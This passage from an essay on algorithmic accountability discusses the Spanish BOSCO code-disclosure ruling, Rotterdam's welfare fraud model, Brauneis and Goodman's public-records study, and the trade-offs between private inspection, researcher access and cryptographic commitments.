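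The Spanish judges gave particular importance to the fact that no independent authority made sure such programs worked correctly. A government that created a competent one would have a better argument for keeping code from outsiders. The court ordered the state to give the code to Civio, not to publish it, and suggested that the state could reduce the risk to its copyright by forbidding Civio to pass the code on or by requiring confidentiality.

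BOSCO applies rules that people wrote into its code, not a model learned from data, so a reader can compare the code with the legal conditions for qualifying. Rotterdam's fraud model can't be checked this way, because no law specifies what score it should have given a 25-year-old. The ruling is a strong precedent for programs that apply legal conditions. To check a learned model as thoroughly, a watchdog would also need its weights and test results.

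### Records that nobody kept

The right to demand documents is of little use if the documents don't exist. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, two American law professors, describe this problem in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 states, asking about six programs that made predictions for local and state governments. They wanted to learn what policy choices the programs contained and whether the programs were useful and fair. In almost every case, they didn't get enough information to tell.

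Brauneis and Goodman concluded that companies' claims of trade secrecy were part of the problem, but not the biggest part. Agencies often lacked adequate records of what they wanted a program to achieve, how they had put it into practice, and whether anyone had checked that it worked. Brauneis and Goodman argue that agencies should create such records and get more information from their contractors about how the programs were developed. They think this would usually improve transparency far more than releasing code.

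Their findings suggest that, at least for the agencies that use these systems, Kroll was too optimistic in later claiming that information about a system's purpose and testing almost always exists. A contractor may have records that the agency never asked for. But if nobody wrote down why a model uses a certain fact about people, neither publication nor private inspection can recover the reason. Rotterdam's court of audit had the same difficulty when it tried to trace how the city had made its ethical choices. For understanding a system's origins, a duty to keep records may therefore matter more than who is allowed to read them.

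### Checking the inspectors

De Laat admits that under his proposal, accountability happens "behind closed doors". The public would have to trust the inspectors, much as it now has to trust the operators. If an inspector approves a system without publishing the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the system has no serious faults or the inspector lacked the time, skill or independence to find them.

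One expert with private access to the code of New York's DNA program found an undisclosed step, but other scientists could measure its effect only after the code became public.

The Rotterdam case is better evidence for official inspection, because the city's court of audit warned about the fraud model two years before the journalists published their investigation. The auditors didn't need to put the model online to do this, but they did publish their report, so citizens and councillors could read the warning and ask what the city was doing about it.

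An inspector has a duty to examine a system, while published code may go unread by anyone competent for years, so publication doesn't guarantee a better check. But inspectors usually have a limited set of questions, and outsiders may think of others. Researcher access under the Digital Services Act is useful here because researchers can choose what to study within the risks the Act lists, and they must publish what they find. A regulator must still approve their requests, and other researchers may need the same confidential data to check the results.

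A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to the version of the model it showed an inspector, then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its later decisions came from that version. The public would know that the company was using the model the inspector had approved, but would still need the inspector's report to learn what the model did and why the inspector had approved it.
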